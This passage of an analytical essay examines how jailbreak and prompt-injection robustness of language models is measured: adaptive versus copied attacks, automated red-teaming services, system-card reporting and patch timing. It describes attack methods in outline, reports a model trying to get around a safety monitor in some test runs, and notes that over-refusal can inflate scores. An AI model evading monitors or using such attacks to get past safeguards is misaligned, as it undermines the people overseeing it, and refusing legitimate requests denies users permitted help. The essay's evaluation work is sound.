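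An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and broke the 70-billion-parameter version of the Meta SecAlign defence 96% of the time. In a test by He and colleagues, a four-billion-parameter attacker succeeded only 12.5% of the time against an eight-billion-parameter version. Much of the gap may come from the target, since the same search hijacked the undefended small model in only 17.5% of tasks. Even so, a report that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" is of little use unless it also names the attacking model and the number of attempts.

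### Four red-teaming services

A direct comparison between a fixed catalogue and an agent that chooses its own attacks would be more useful to someone buying a testing tool. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind AutoRedTeamer, comes close to this. The researchers ran four automated services on 46 scenarios in ten real applications, three times each, and checked success against the applications' own records rather than the services' reports.

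Dreadnode, Promptfoo and PyRIT each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs, and DeepTeam succeeded in 29. Dreadnode uses an autonomous agent to carry out the attack, while Promptfoo organises its tests around plugins and attack strategies. PyRIT runs configurable attack workflows, and DeepTeam is similar to PyRIT.

The tie does not show that catalogues are as good as agents. All four services generate attacks for the scenario they are given, so none is a purely static suite. When the attack was placed in a document or message for the target agent to find, each service could make only one injection per run and could not learn from a failure. Those rules remove much of an adaptive attacker's advantage.

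The services also found mostly the same weaknesses. Together they succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all four succeeded in 12 of those. In four scenarios only one service succeeded, and only in one of its three runs, so these differences may be luck. In one scenario Promptfoo failed in all three counted runs, but the paper's case study describes it succeeding there. In three applications, which had 14 scenarios in total, no service succeeded. Zhou and colleagues stress that such a result does not show that an application is secure.

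### The case for cheap, known attacks

Known attacks are still useful, first because they take fewer resources to run. One static attack on 80 scenarios takes 80 runs. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search failed on about 20 of 80 scenarios with undefended GPT-5 Mini, and at 800 queries each, those failures alone would take about 16,000 queries. Automated services can also be inexpensive. In *GreyZone*, PyRIT's model calls cost between half a cent and two cents per run at GPT-4.1 Mini prices. Most testers don't have the resources for a human competition or a training run on the scale of GPT-Red's.

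Known attacks are also good at catching regressions, meaning failures that return after an update. For this purpose a patched attack is valuable, because the tester knows that the previous version blocked it and any success is a change for the worse. Suppose an update reopens 2% of a large set of patched attacks. A random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.02)^{150}\approx 95\%$$

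Another argument is that most people who misuse a model will start with attacks they can copy. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured what misusers try first, or how many give up when that fails. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument for filters, which they call useful because they stop some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", even though their own attacks got through.

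Casual and skilled attackers are also getting harder to tell apart, because someone who can download a model and a script no longer needs much skill to adapt an attack. The attacker model that He and colleagues used has only four billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with no added defence, static attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average, while the genetic search with this small attacker hijacked the model in 92.5% of the 40 tasks.

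Testers should therefore give more weight to a copied attack's success than to its failure. If the attack works, the model has a weakness that almost anyone can exploit, and testers do not need a stronger attacker to prove it. They learn much less from a failure, as the zeros for GPT-5 Mini show.

Adapting known attacks can also make a test stronger. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a tool that turns a benchmark's fixed templates into adaptive attacks and looks for ones that differ substantially from each other. A retrieving generator could adapt its own library in a similar way, sending each technique first as published and then in versions revised after each failure. Reporting the two success rates separately would show how much of the model's apparent robustness depends on the attacker not adapting.

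## Developers' and evaluators' reports: how the age of an attack is recorded

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how its safeguards performed in tests. To interpret a jailbreak score in a system card, a reader needs to know whether the attacks were public, how old they were, whether the testers chose them because they had once worked, and whether the developer could have trained on them. OpenAI's 2026 cards give some of this information. They give the most precise dates for a test of hacking ability, where the concern is that the model may have memorized old material.

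### From known jailbreaks to generated ones

In December 2025, OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 with an adaptation of StrongReject, an academic test that inserts a known jailbreak into a harmful request. OpenAI could have trained on those jailbreaks. The test had also become too easy, so OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

Removing easy examples makes differences between models easier to see, but it changes what the score means. If a model fails 2 of 100 examples, removing 80 that every model passes raises its failure rate from 2% to 10%. Readers can compare scores from the filtered test with each other, but not with scores from the full test.

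OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which attackers hold a conversation with the model, adapt to its answers and escalate, using strategies from OpenAI's internal red teaming. OpenAI doesn't give dates for these strategies. The model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt, so the score is one minus the rate at which at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI warns that with many attempts the grader also has to be right every time, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, did about as well as GPT-5.5.

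OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the conversational test and adds a static suite. Attacking models such as GPT-Red, told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, wrote its prompts. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

OpenAI reports only the combined refusal rates, but these limit what the rates on the held-out half could have been. If a model refuses a share $r$ of all the prompts, its refusal rate $h$ on the held-out half satisfies

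$$\max(0,\,2r-1)\;\le\; h\;\le\;\min(1,\,2r)$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula in the way least favourable to Astra.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, all prompts | GPT-6 Astra, all prompts | Sol, highest possible on held-out half | Astra, lowest possible on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 20.6% | 96.4% |
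| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83.0% |

In the first three categories, Astra must have done far better than Sol against the held-out attacker, however the failures were distributed. For cybersecurity, the limits overlap, so the published figures can't rule out that the gain came entirely from the attacker OpenAI had trained against. The other rows make this unlikely, but cybersecurity is the category OpenAI quotes in its post about the path to Astra. The sentence in that post compares 91.5% with 59% and omits the card's caveat that the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

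The caveat matters because attacks aimed at one model make that model look less robust than it is. Imagine two models that each resist half of all new attacks and have unrelated weaknesses. If a suite contained only attacks that broke the first model, the first would refuse 0% of them and the second 50%, although the models are equally robust. This kind of selection can explain Sol's low score but not Astra's high one. Astra's score shows that it resists attacks that work on its predecessors, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra would resist attacks aimed at it.

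A held-out attacker may also use the same techniques as the one used in training. For the conversational test, OpenAI says that the held-out attackers were "quite different from the attackers used for training", which is a stronger safeguard than holding them out alone. It does not say this about the static suite.

### Known, varied and new attacks on one model

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its filters switched on. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, tried systematic variations of established attacks and ran automated searches for new ones. It tested the cybersecurity jailbreaks on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known software flaws into working exploits. Neither the old jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit. The automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them.

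This is close to an ideal experiment on attack age, since it tries attacks of increasing novelty on a single target. But OpenAI gives no counts, and help with developing an exploit may be a lower bar than a finished exploit. The searches also had advantages besides novelty. OpenAI's red-teamers could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and one measured part of the work used about 200,000 GPU-hours on the target's side alone.

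Four private companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which is more than an ordinary user can see but less than OpenAI's own team could. Because OpenAI's internal searches succeeded, the companies' failure to find such a jailbreak is weak evidence that none existed, unless OpenAI had already fixed what it found.

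### How quickly a fixed test wears out

OpenAI's prompt injection results show how quickly a static suite can stop being useful. The table gives the robustness OpenAI reported in July 2026 against two sets of known attacks, one on connectors (links to outside services) and a stronger one on search and function calls.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
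| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The connector test lost nearly all its power to detect a weakness between GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2, released a month later. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both sets. The automated evaluations by GPT-Red that replaced them are also becoming less able to detect weaknesses. Robustness to injections hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% on Astra. On attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, it reached 99.99%, which OpenAI describes as saturated. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so these scores partly measure how well the model has learned to resist one attacker.

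Gray Swan, an outside tester, tried 1,810 attacks from two of its 2026 contest rounds, the later one in April. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on Sol. At Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The internal and outside tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the gap may have several causes. Gray Swan's is the only test in the card's robustness section whose attacks are dated, though only by contest round. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had seen any of them before. After an earlier contest, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had succeeded on their own models.

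OpenAI was much more exact about dates when it tested hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had recalled old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version containing only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol on it.

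A jailbreak suite could use the same rule but compare an attack's publication date with the date the safeguards last changed, because a developer can add safety training or a filter long after the model's knowledge cutoff. System cards seldom have another reason to include the date of the last safeguard change, and a tester outside the company would have to ask for it.

### The model behind the name

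Scores can also change because the model or the rules changed while the name stayed the same. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released. A score for "GPT-5.5" in a September card may therefore come from a model with several months of additional patches.

Developers can also move the refusal boundary, the line between requests that a model should answer and those it should refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), relays that OpenAI adjusted this boundary for high-risk requests in both new models after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. The adjustment partly offset the decline. A stricter boundary can raise a model's jailbreak-resistance score even if the technique works as well as before on requests the model still answers. OpenAI similarly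 warns that the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the previous family, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

A developer can also start allowing requests it used to block. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block mostly the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but it now lets the model help with some searches for software vulnerabilities. A judge that still applied the older rules would count some of those permitted answers as successful attacks.

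Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with outside partners. Evaluators who adopt such a scale will have to record which version they used, because revising a threshold would change the number of jailbreaks counted as serious. A dated change log helps with all of these problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has one, and two days after publication Anthropic used it to record that several figures had the wrong model name.

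### A government comparison with a common jailbreak

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government centre that ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

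A gap of 86 points is far too large to be due to chance, and it matters to anyone choosing a model, because an attacker could copy the technique. But it is weaker evidence of how the models would respond to a new attack. Suppose two developers' models each resist half of all new attacks, but one developer blocks a published attack within two weeks and the other takes six months. In a test with three-month-old attacks, the success rate would be near zero against the first model and 50% against the second, while in a test with week-old attacks it would be 50% against both.

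Both results would be correct. The first measures exposure to public attacks on that date, which depends on how fast each company patches its models. The second comes closer to measuring what the models can withstand without a patch. The distinction is sharper for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because a later patch doesn't reach copies already downloaded.

A comparison that uses only one technique can also depend heavily on which technique the tester picks. In the thirty-attack study, a tester who used only one version of JAIL-CON would have ranked GPT-OSS-120B far above GPT-5.1 and missed its weakness to Mousetrap.

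### Patching speed as part of the defence

If patching speed affects the score so much, one response is to measure it directly, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) do in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In theirs, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers try to evade the safeguards and estimates how much effort that takes. The developer then puts the estimate into a model of how many would-be misusers the effort would deter, and keeps updating it after release as new jailbreaks appear.

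In this argument a jailbreak doesn't refute the claim of safety by itself. What matters is how long it stays usable. If jailbreaks that work become public at a steady rate $\lambda$ and each stays open for an average time $d$, the average number open at any moment is

$$N=\lambda d$$

If four new jailbreaks are published each month, a developer who takes two weeks to patch each one has two unpatched on average, and a developer who takes six months has 24.

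It is hard to decide when an attack is closed. A filter that blocks the reported text closes the attack in that wording, but the technique may still work. The safety case therefore proposes testing the developer's response with many variants of each jailbreak found. *Rapid Response* is an early example of such a test and reports success rates for both the original strategies and unseen variants. The argument also depends on the developer hearing about the jailbreak. If its owner keeps it private, it has no patch date, and $d$ could be years.

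A recent example shows how quickly a developer can patch a model and how little a retest on the same material reveals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a variant that lacked the separate biological filters and rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test.

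The fix apparently took about a week. But the perfect score came from the benchmark on which SecureBio had found the problem, so it doesn't show how the variant would handle other wordings. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have encountered this gap. SecureBio also says the variants share one checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights). A report that identified the variants only by checkpoint could therefore have listed opposite results for what looked like the same model.

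### Ways to renew a test

A living suite keeps adding attacks, as the current version of Jailbreak Foundry can do by searching for recent papers. Anthropic did something similar by hand for Claude Sonnet 5, updating its tests on tracking and surveillance to follow changes in how people attack models. Such a suite needs constant maintenance, and changes to the suite alone can change a model's score.

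For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety monitor in 5% of runs on the first version of one of OpenAI's alignment tests. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version. Some of the difference may be due to chance or a change of model snapshot, but a reader who compared the old figure with a new model's would not know how much.

Regenerating the prompts takes less work. The tester keeps the list of techniques and has a language model write new prompts for every round, so a filter for last year's wording no longer helps. Comparisons between years then depend on which model wrote the prompts, so the tester has to keep an old model running alongside the newest.

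Private held-out attacks can stay the same from year to year, so they are the best of these methods for long comparisons. However, outsiders must rely on the evaluator's account of their quality, and the attacks don't stay private indefinitely, because every test of a model on its developer's servers sends the developer a copy of the prompts. A developer that agrees not to train on the prompts may still add a defence after an automatic monitor flags them. An evaluator can delay this by using only part of the set in each test, but each result then has a larger error.

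People in prize contests may try attacks that no library contains. The contests require prize money and weeks of organisation, and their results depend on who enters, so a lower success rate this year could mean a stronger model or weaker competitors. Organisers can replay the winning attacks on later models, as Gray Swan did with its 1,810 attacks, but those attacks are then a static suite, selected because they worked on that contest's models.

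Evaluators can partly restore comparability by also running the old model on the new suite. Suppose an old model failed on 20% of last year's suite and its successor fails on 24% of this year's. The successor looks worse, but if the old model fails on 30% of this year's suite, the successor is six percentage points better on the same attacks. Evaluators have to run this test while the old model is still available. For a commercial model that may be only months, so it's safest to run both suites on every model during the changeover.

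### What a dated result should state

A useful record lists two publication dates for each attack, one for the technique and one for the wording, because a new post may describe an old technique. It also lists the test date, the exact model version, which filters were on, and when the developer last changed the safeguards. The last items are whether the developer has patched the attack and how the tester knows, though testers outside the company will often have to enter "unknown" for the patch.

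Reports should give the success rate of the best attack as well as the mean, and should separate results for a frozen core of attacks from those for a fresh suite. The frozen core stays the same in every round to catch regressions, but a falling success rate on it is poor evidence of general safety. Results on the fresh suite are better evidence, provided its attacks are newer than the last change to the safeguards.

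The bookshop assistant that gave away the endings of detective novels inside crosswords might produce this invented row:

| Attack | Test date | Model version | Patch status | This attack | Frozen core | Fresh suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question hidden in a crossword. Technique: paper, 2023. Wording: forum post, 12 March 2026 | 20 September 2026 | Assistant 2.1, filters on, safeguards last changed 1 September | Developer announced a fix in June | 3 of 100 requests as posted, 38 of 100 reworded | 30 attacks: mean 2%, best 9% | 10 attacks published after 1 September: mean 14%, best 46% |

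The wording was 192 days old when it was tested, and the technique was about three years old. The developer had announced a fix, and the posted text almost never worked, but results with the reworded version show that the fix mostly covered that one text. The patch status should therefore record both the tester's findings and the developer's announcement.

If the bookshop had published only the mean over all 40 attacks in the two suites, it would have reported a success rate of 5%, or a measured robustness of 95%. Readers could not have told that one attack less than three weeks old had worked on nearly half the requests. The row should also link to a short description of the judge, its error rates, the number of attempts per request and the rules for what counts as a harmful answer. If any of these changes, the tester needs to rerun the frozen core before comparing the new row with the old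 one.
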